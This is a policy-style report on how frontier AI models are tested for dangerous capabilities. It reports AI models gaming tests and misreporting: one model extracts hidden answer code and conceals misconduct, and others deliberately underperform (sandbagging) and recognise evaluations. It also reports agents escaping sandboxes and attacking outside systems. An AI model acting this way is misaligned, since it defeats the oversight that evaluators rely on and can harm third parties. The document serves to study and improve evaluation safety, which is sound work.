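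The February estimate didn't depend much on any single past model. Leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check can't show whether the next model will follow the trend, and AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

Nobody knows exactly how far the two models exceeded the trend, because AISI's suite, like METR's software tasks, is now too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI also could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

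This is one record in one field, but it suggests that a buffer based on the best estimate of the trend is too small. Developers would do better to plan for a doubling time well below that estimate. If they test every six months, planning for a doubling time of 3 months instead of 4.7 would lower the alarm from 41% of the threshold to 25%.

### Changes after the last test

A model can also become more capable after evaluators have tested it. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint that finished Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. A buffer that allows only for new model releases would not cover such improvements.

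People find better ways to use a model even when the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that prompting and tools often improve rapidly after a release. AISI's trend may also understate what attackers could do, because the tests behind it limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in AISI's simulated networks.

The buffer has to cover these gains as well as growth between models. Suppose a developer expects better prompting and tools to make the tasks its model can manage 50% longer before the next test. Total growth is then 2.8 × 1.5, or about 4.2, so the alarm has to sound at 24% of the threshold instead of 35%. The Forum also suggests treating test results as valid for only a limited time. A developer could set that period before release and retest the model when it ends, using the best methods users have found by then.

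## Does a low score show that a model lacks the capability?

A low score shows that a model lacks a capability only if evaluators can rule out three other explanations. The model may have refused to do the task. The evaluators may have elicited the capability poorly, for example with unclear prompts, faulty tools or too little computation. Or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators can largely correct for refusals, and with effort they can reduce poor elicitation, but they have no reliable way to rule out sandbagging.

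### How evaluators tell the causes apart

| Cause | Typical signs | What evaluators try |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Errors on hard points that persist whatever the evaluators change | More elicitation, until it stops helping |
| Refusal | The model declines, or does only part of the task | A version of the model with fewer refusals |
| Poor elicitation | The same avoidable mistake in many attempts | Better prompts and tools, more computation, further training |
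| Sandbagging | Unexpectedly low scores, or reasoning that doesn't match the answer | Reading the model's reasoning, training it on the task |

Refusals are usually the easiest to deal with. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right. It scores 30%, but it would have scored 50% if it had done equally well on the questions it refused, and 70% if it had got them all right. Evaluators can find out how much it knows by testing a version that refuses less. But they first have to notice the refusals, and some are disguised. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives the examples of a model that wrongly claims it can't use the internet, and one that does part of a task and suggests somebody else finish it. An automated grader would probably mark both as ordinary failures.

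According to METR, poor elicitation tends to show up as the same mistake repeated in the same direction, which an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty probably needs a better prompt, whereas one that sometimes overestimates it and sometimes underestimates it may have poor judgement. If a model's scores are erratic, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, evaluators should look for a fault in the task or the tools before they conclude anything about the model.

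Charnock and colleagues say that seeing the reasoning a model writes before it answers can also help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit. For example, the reasoning might show that the model worked out the correct answer and then gave a different one.

Evaluators can't directly observe that a model lacks a capability. They infer it when all their attempts to elicit the capability fail, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on how good those attempts were.

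### Elicitation as a procedure

METR's guidelines date from March 2024 but do not depend on any particular model. They divide the tasks into a development set, on which evaluators can experiment, and a test set, which provides the final score. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a version of the model that has been trained to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold (the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results).
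2. Run the development tasks, read the failures and fix what can be fixed.
3. Repeat until the stopping rule is met.
4. Run the test tasks, correct any failures that say nothing about ability, and count the rest.
5. Look for warning signs, check the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known, and write a report.

The second step depends on sorting failures into three kinds. A *spurious* failure, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A *real* failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A *trade-off* has an easy fix that might lower performance on other tasks. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if evaluators tell it to check less, it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

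Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and of the 60 failures, 25 are spurious, 10 are trade-offs and 25 are real. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count spurious failures as successes, which raises the score from 40% to 65%. Evaluators may also count trade-offs as successes, which raises it to 75%, or try to fix them on the development tasks and count any that remain as failures. These scores are generous because a model that gets past a spurious failure might then fail for a real reason. METR also acknowledges that treating real failures as spurious may exaggerate what a model can do. Fixing the fault and rerunning the task takes longer but gives a more accurate score.

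Evaluators can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important. That number is arbitrary, but using it is better than stopping when the deadline arrives. At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later checks this by trying to find one. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

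The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, focuses on whether a particular technique works. Researchers who follow it choose a baseline and a method of analysis, run a pilot study, and report techniques that failed as well as those that helped. They also keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the model.

Elicitation can overstate ability as well as understate it. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30%, and evaluators try 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks. The best prompt will score about 42% on average, by luck. Its score would fall back to about 30% on a fresh set of tasks, which is why METR and AISI both want evaluators to keep test tasks separate from those used for elicitation.

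### How much elicitation adds

Ordinary training after the main training run can greatly raise a model's score. METR (2024) tested successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing servers and answering science questions. The raw model succeeded at 5% of them, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded at 30% using the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and had the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model choosing among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

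Evaluators who choose an unsuitable scaffold can make a model look weaker without realising it. METR found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds across five models, argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. METR also tentatively suggested that elicitation adds little once a developer has trained a model competently, but it tried only a few techniques and lacked full access to the model.

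AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have. Even a fivefold increase exceeds the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggers a new full assessment under METR's template, so changing the elicitation could affect performance more than changing the model.

More recent work measures how scores change with the computation a model uses during a task. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models with far more tokens than usual, summaries of earlier work when it became too long for a model to take in, and repeated chances to submit answers. The table gives the average gains from raising the token budget.

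| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
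| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each one was worth about 8 points. The software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but multiplying it by more than 600 still made almost no difference.

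Hacking tests were among those where scores rose most with more computation. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores at that limit may therefore be well below what they could achieve for an attacker who let them run longer.

### Why quick screens suffer most

Quick screens get the least elicitation because evaluators run them on many models, usually with standard prompts and a fixed budget, and rarely have time to read all the failures. If a model scores low enough to pass a screen, evaluators may never examine it more closely, so they may not discover that better elicitation would have changed the result.

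AISI's results give good reason to doubt that poor elicitation cancels out when evaluators compare two models under the same conditions, as they often hope it will. The newer models generally did better at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. Suppose an old model and a new one both score 40% with a small budget, but a larger budget would raise the old one to 45% and the new one to 60%. A quick screen would show no difference, and under a scheme that compares new models with earlier ones, testing could stop.

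The Frontier Model Forum says that when a new model is only a modest improvement, evaluators may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. In this example, evaluators who did so would add 5 points to the new model's score when they should add 20. A safer method would be to give every new model a few long attempts at the hardest tasks, even in a quick screen. If those attempts succeed where the short ones failed, the evaluators know that the standard budget understates the model's capability.

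Outside evaluators have the additional problem that they may be unable to train a model further, which is the method that has worked best in experiments with hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators can often only send a model queries and read its replies, whereas further training requires much deeper access.

### Password-locked models

To test whether training can recover a hidden ability, researchers need models whose real ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password showed the model's true ability. The researchers then tested whether further training could bring the model up to that score without the password.

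On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had. A broad multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one-letter answer gave the model much less to learn from.

Training a model on good answers to one type of problem also restored its performance on others, and could bring out abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. Evaluators might therefore be able to train a model on harmless examples and see whether a hidden harmful ability appears as well. The experiments did not involve dangerous tasks, so they don't establish that this would work.

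Training was less successful when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked model did better than the weaker one but did not reach its full ability, however many examples it saw. Evaluators would have a similar problem if a model's hidden skill exceeded that of the best human experts, because they could not write good enough examples. They could instead let the model make many attempts and reward the good ones. In the experiments, this recovered most of the hidden performance, but only when the model's early attempts were good enough to build on, because the method needs some good attempts to reward.

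The larger doubt is whether a password-locked model resembles one that has started sandbagging for its own reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a team of testers look for sandbagging in ten models. Training on the task gave positive results, but the paper warns that it may be easier to elicit capabilities from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals developed in training or reasoning during the test. The testers tried several other promising methods only after the game, when the answers were no longer hidden from them. Ten models and one team are also too few to establish a detection rate.

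Researchers have also tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that such detectors vary from model to model and do poorly on kinds of deception they were not trained on. A negative result on a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model is not sandbagging.

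### Training for the worst case

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that somebody will remove its safety training and try to make it more dangerous. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried this itself, using what it called malicious fine-tuning. It trained gpt-oss on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment. Such training produces a more dangerous model than the one the company plans to release, so the company has to keep the fine-tuned version secure.

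The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This is much better evidence than a low score from the ordinary model, which might mainly have measured refusals. But the comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Since o3 had outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions, some experts might have placed it closer to the threshold than OpenAI did.

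Others may also train the model better than OpenAI did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes such tests as replacing the people or models that evaluators are worried about with an adversary at least as dangerous. But training methods and scaffolds may improve radically after an open release. OpenAI probably had more skill and computation than almost any attacker in 2025, so its test may have set a reasonable upper limit on what anyone could do with the weights at the time. It is a much weaker limit on what somebody could do with them three years later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them.

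### How scoring changes the result

Evaluators can disagree about a model's ability even when they have the same record of what it did. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

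| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, this gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

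Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a clear fault. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

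The right choice also depends on the danger being tested. Finding an unintended way to get a good mark is weak evidence of whether a model can do months of AI research. But in a hacking test, finding a flaw that the designers overlooked may be the skill evaluators worry about.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement seems sensible, but it did not come from METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

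When a model can answer more than once, its score also depends on which answers count. In its study of token budgets, AISI counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. When it counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any correct answer is reasonable for tests of hacking, because an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked. A novice in a laboratory may not know which answer is right, so the first or last answer is probably a better measure of how much the model would help them.

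Telling a model whether its answer is correct can also raise its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models received this feedback and 9 points when they did not.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not publish a figure for how often this happened. Recognising a test does not imply sandbagging, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that it was trying to score well on METR's software tasks at least some of the time. But a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, so evaluators have less reason to assume that its score represents what it would do elsewhere.

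Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and their test detects the capability 90% of the time with no false alarms. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the capability falls to about 1.1%. If there is also a 20% chance that a model with the capability would recognise the test and deliberately fail, the chance falls only to 3%. With a 50% chance of deliberate failure, it falls only to almost 6%. Repeating the test might not help much, since a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

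Nobody knows how likely models are to fail tests deliberately, and the likelihood probably varies between models and tests. Evaluators can look for evidence beyond test scores. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol during internal use, including attempts to conceal misconduct, because this suggested that the company would notice more serious problems. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on how its written reasoning looks, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

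A later model with a cleaner record might therefore be more worrying. It could be better behaved or have learned to avoid detection. METR says that evaluators can't tell which is true with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

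## How can a capability be tested when the test itself could do harm?

Elicitation can make a test more dangerous because it often involves removing a model's safeguards and giving it better tools. Evaluators can replace the harmful part of a test with something safer, or give the model more freedom only in stages, but they learn less about what an attacker could do with the model.

### Four ways a test can do harm

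In some tests, completing the task would itself be harmful, as it would be if the task were to make a dangerous virus. In a test of self-replication, a model that copied itself to strangers' computers might be impossible to remove.

In other tests, the model's answers are dangerous information, even though nobody does anything harmful. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI staff got a chatbot to give them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions for making a biological weapon. The New York Times, which reported the story, agreed not to name the chatbot. Anyone who stole the record of such a test would have the dangerous information without needing the chatbot.

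Elicitation can also create a more dangerous version of the model, as OpenAI did on purpose when it trained gpt-oss for the worst case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the company studied the effects of flawed training by training a model on 80 sets of tasks where cheating could earn high scores. In later tests, the model would attack other systems and give advice on making bioweapons to earn a good score. A second language model simulated the result of each action, so the attacks affected no real systems. But anyone who stole the weights would have had a model with far fewer restraints than the ones Anthropic sells.

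Finally, an agent under test may affect people outside the test. In 2026, agents in cyber evaluations at several organisations acted on real outside systems. Anthropic considers hacking tests unusually prone to this, because they reward persistence and inventive ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. But the AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* points out that more capable models are harder to test safely. In a hacking test, an agent could use the skill being measured to escape the sandbox.

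One test can involve several of these hazards. If evaluators remove a model's safeguards and ask it to attack a simulated network, they create a more dangerous model, an agent that might act outside the test, and perhaps a record of attacks that would work elsewhere. Restricting access to the record would address only the last hazard.

### Which tests evaluators paused in 2026

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing the records of earlier ones. It restarted internal tests after a brief pause. External tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", Reuters reported on 31 August, the day Anthropic announced that they had resumed. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

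AISI ended the tests it was running, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It reported its incident on 4 August and resumed most evaluation activity about eight weeks later, in the week of 1 October. The pause covered only AISI's riskiest tests, but it came at a bad time for outside testing, because during those weeks OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By later that month AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

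*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three changes the institute made before resuming testing. It tightened controls on internet access, which it had previously given agents because an attacker would have it. It began monitoring evaluations as they run. It also reassessed how it designs tests and the environments they run in. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, which would be one of the easier faults to correct. AISI describes the three changes as a first phase.

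Anthropic has published more detailed rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before each one.
- Evaluators confirm that the task is possible, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it.
- The prompt states what the agent may and may not do. It says "You should not access the internet", which remains a clear instruction even if somebody has set up the environment wrongly, and not "You do not have internet access", which might turn out to be false.
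- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond its limits.

OpenAI's pause was later and shorter. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September, after an incident during training, and resumed training on 1 October without access to the live internet. Anthropic had by then announced that it was ending live internet access in all its internal tests, so some tests are still restricted now that the pauses are over.

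The outside evaluator Irregular also fixed a fault in one of its test scenarios and told those affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that such a fault raises questions about old results as well as about safety. Evaluators who do not record how they set up each run may be unable to tell months later which scores a newly discovered fault affected.

On 16 October, three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task requires, and starting or resuming an evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This takes the decision away from the team running the test, which may be under pressure to finish before a release, but it helps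 only if the leaders are under less pressure.

### Safer substitutes and what they leave out

Evaluators have four main ways to make a test safer. Each leaves out something different and is therefore likely to mislead them in a different way.

| Substitute | What it gives up | Which way the result may err |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless organisms | Obtaining and handling the dangerous organism | Usually overstates an attacker's chance of success, but may understate the model's help if that help matters most for the parts left out |
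| Simulated targets | Active defenders, real users and the variety of real networks | Too high if defenders would have stopped the attack, too low if a real network has more ways in |
| Offline tasks | Live websites, new information and contact with other people | Usually too low |
| Withheld or classified questions | Outside scrutiny more than realism | Avoids scores inflated by leaked answers, but undiscovered faults can push a score either way |

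The 2025 laboratory trial used a harmless virus to test whether models helped novices, and a more recent experiment used harmless viruses to study design. CSIS reports that researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This is strong evidence that the models can help design a whole virus, and nobody had to make one that infects people to get it. It doesn't show how often the same method would work for a human virus. It is also weak evidence about novices, because the researchers were experts with specially trained models and an extensive laboratory.

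The usual concern with simulated targets is that they are too easy. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on frontier safety, describes capture-the-flag exercises as toy examples designed mainly for entertainment and training, and says that very difficult tests, at the level of a capability threshold, were missing. AISI's later networks are much harder, but even Zero Energy had no defenders.

A simulated network can also be harder to attack than a real one. Its designers decide which weaknesses to include, while a real company may have computers it has forgotten about and employees who can be tricked. A failed attack on a simulated network is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A successful attack shows that the model can do that task, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one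 context carries over to another.

In the safest kind of simulation, which Anthropic used for its deliberately misaligned model, another language model invents the result of every action. This is a good way to find out what an agent would try to do, but a much worse way to find out whether the attempt would work, because the second model may let a faulty attack succeed or make a sound one fail.

OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages that agents can search and read. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". This seems plausible for tasks that consist mainly of finding and reading information, but less so for tasks in which an attacker would download a new tool, try it on a live service and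 change plans based on the response. Evaluators could add likely tools to the collection, but they would have to guess which ones an agent would try to use.

An offline test is not completely isolated. OpenAI had agents attack its own safeguards, and they found flaws that let them escape the virtual machines meant to contain them, according to Engadget. OpenAI says it has reported and fixed these flaws. It also says it cannot disconnect its systems entirely because staff need outside connections to run and supervise the experiments, ynet reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams to work at sites around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. His objection is to isolating whole data centres,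 and isolating a single high-risk test in one room would be much cheaper.

Withholding questions solves a different problem, which is that models may have seen a published test in training. Suppose a model can answer half of a set of questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the set. It will score 60% instead of 50%, because it gets all of the memorised fifth right and half of the rest. Song, Xue and colleagues recommend in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) that evaluators keep test materials secure, partly so that developers cannot game them. In October 2026, Scale AI introduced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has kept the data private for this reason, and that the best models get about 67% right.

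Secrecy can also make a test more realistic, because evaluators can include details that nobody should publish. This matters most for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the US government's agreements with five leading developers allow testing in classified environments, and developers also supply model versions with reduced guardrails. But when a test is secret, fewer people can check its questions and grading. Outsiders have found serious faults in many public tests, and there is no reason to think secret tests have fewer.

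### Giving an agent more access in steps

Evaluators can also limit the danger by starting with an easy task, few tools and no outside access, then increasing the difficulty, tools or access one at a time, only after they understand the previous results. Developers use similar staged schemes to save effort, but here the purpose is to avoid an accident. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) accepts easier tests and weak elicitation as long as the developer is running the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

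Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a proposal for three levels of hacking tests. Agents would first attack simulated networks, then work in closely monitored environments with authorised targets and decoy data. The third level, access to other outside systems, would be exceptional and would require a list of permitted targets and human approval.

Anthropic's rules apply the same idea to the sandbox. Evaluators first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then ask it to try to escape. They do this without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it escapes.

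Stepped testing works if danger grows gradually, so that evaluators see small problems before large ones. It can fail if a single step gives the agent the only thing it lacked to do serious harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent tries to attack something outside its assigned task in 1% of one-hour runs, 3% of four-hour runs and 8% of twelve-hour runs, and that half of these attempts would succeed if the agent could reach a target. The evaluators do 100 runs at each step and connect the agent to the internet only at step 4.

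| Step | Time per run | Internet access | Successful attacks on outsiders expected | Successful attacks on decoys expected, if the evaluators provide them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | None | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 hours | None | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12 hours | None | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 hours | Live | 4 | Not needed |

If the evaluators count only successful attacks on outsiders, they see none in the first 300 runs. When they then connect the agent to the internet, the chance of at least one successful attack in the next 100 runs is 98%. The agent is no more capable or reckless in step 4 than in step 3, but it now has the connection it needs to attack outsiders. The lack of successful attacks in the first three steps therefore gave no information about what would happen once the agent was connected.

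Decoys make the increase gradual. If the evaluators set up their own imitations of outside systems, they can expect about four successful attacks at step 3, which would give them good reason to stop before step 4. Even without decoys, they could have noticed that attempts were becoming more common. Evaluators should therefore record what an agent tries to do as well as what it achieves.

This depends on having enough runs. At step 2, there is a 22% chance that none of the 100 runs would include a successful attack on a decoy. Diario TI reports that 10 of 122 runs in AISI's 2026 tests included unauthorised actions. At that rate, evaluators would need 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some problems are much rarer. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found three cases in a review of more than 141,000 runs. The rate was probably higher among runs where the agent could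 reach the internet.

Decoys are also less useful if the agent recognises them and behaves differently. Evaluators can prepare for a missing connection only because they know it is missing, but a new version of the model may gain a missing skill during training, and the danger could then jump even though the model's access stays the same. It would be prudent to start again from a low step with each substantially changed model, and to change only one thing at a time so that evaluators know what caused any new behaviour.

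In biology, evaluators can move from written questions to tests with harmless organisms, but there are no gradual steps from there to a virus that could cause an epidemic. Because that last step would itself be the harm, stepped testing has to stop before it.

### Are there tests that nobody should run?

The main argument for realistic tests is that attackers face none of these restrictions, so a model that fails offline may succeed for an attacker with internet access. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says the institute tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

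Easy tests may also produce evidence too weak to act on. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that a developer whose model passes a test of biology knowledge has little reason to take very burdensome precautions, because the test is much easier than making a weapon. If developers will accept only realistic evidence, limiting evaluators to safe, artificial tests could delay safeguards.

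Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the incidents showed the importance of testing. He told The Indian Express that the agents' actions had failed and that AISI had caught and stopped them quickly. He was defending his own government's institute, but it is usually better to discover such behaviour in a supervised test than after a release.

CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after the recent containment failures they should not try to. Diario TI adds that the people and organisations outside a test never agreed to take part. A warning about a dangerous model might benefit them, but that doesn't entitle an evaluator to expose them to the danger without their consent.

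In cybersecurity, these positions are closer than they seem. Evaluators need realistic targets, for the reasons given in the argument about attackers, but the targets don't have to belong to strangers. A company could let evaluators attack a copy of its network while its own defenders respond. Researchers already study persuasion with volunteers, so they could also test whether an agent can trick people who have agreed to take part. Volunteers may be more suspicious than usual, which would make the agent look less capable. That drawback seems acceptable because using volunteers keeps the public out of the experiment.

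Consent is of little help with a virus that spreads from person to person, because an accident could infect people who never agreed to the test. Evaluators also have to measure the benefit of such a test against the best safe substitute, not against no test. Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic, and its results would reduce the chance of a later epidemic of the same size by 1 in 500. Compared with no test, it looks worthwhile. But if a test with a harmless organism would achieve 90% of that reduction, the dangerous test adds a benefit of only 1 in 5,000, which is a fifth of the risk. If the developer would adopt the same safeguards whatever the result, the dangerous test adds no benefit.

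## What do developers decide when testing cannot rule a danger out?

When Anthropic and OpenAI could not show that a new model lacked a dangerous capability, they usually released it with the safeguards they would use if it had the capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025 and OpenAI two months later. This approach lets a developer add safeguards without first proving that the model is dangerous, but the developer still has to show that the safeguards work, which can also be difficult to test.

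### The inability argument

A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards usually argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This is an inability argument, one of three kinds that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable of causing it. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

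Written out in full, the inability argument needs four premises. If they all hold, the model adds little risk of the harm in question.

| Premise | What weakens it as models improve |
|---|---|
| A model can add much to the risk only if it has a particular capability | A stronger model may help in ways the experts did not consider |
| If the model had the capability, the tests would reveal it | Tests become too easy, and a stronger model may be better at hiding what it can do |
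| The tests do not reveal it | The model passes more of them |
| The model will not gain the capability while people are using it | Slightly better prompts or tools may be enough to cross the threshold |

As scores rise, a developer can lose the ability to rule out a danger well before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% on some test, and better elicitation could add up to 15 points. A model that scores 20% would reach 35% at most, so the developer can clear it even if the elicitation was mediocre. A model that scores 50% is also below the threshold, but it might reach 65% with better elicitation, so the developer can't clear it without knowing how good the elicitation was.

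Small doubts about each premise also add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the four premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Suppose that if one were false, the developer would return to its pre-test estimate of a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. The remaining risk is then up to 2% (20% of 10%). This is twice the 1% level at which a developer should act if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

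In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, developers, officials and others from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their joint report says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. These claims seem right for models near a threshold, which are the ones developers most need to judge, but too strong for weak models. A model that can't explain a simple laboratory procedure is very unlikely to guide a novice through a complicated one.

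### Safeguards without proof

Developers can instead treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold. In the example, a cautious developer would add safeguards at 45% rather than wait for proof at 60%, because a model that scores 45% might reach 60% with better elicitation.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights, without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold in this case was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

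Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below this threshold to rule the danger out. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers found its performance qualitatively different from any model they had tested. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still trying to determine whether the model had reached the threshold, and it said that this takes longer as models get closer to one. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, was not close to the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied on an inability argument for Sonnet 4 and on precaution for Opus 4.

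The company had largely made this decision after releasing Sonnet 3.7, when it chose to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use.

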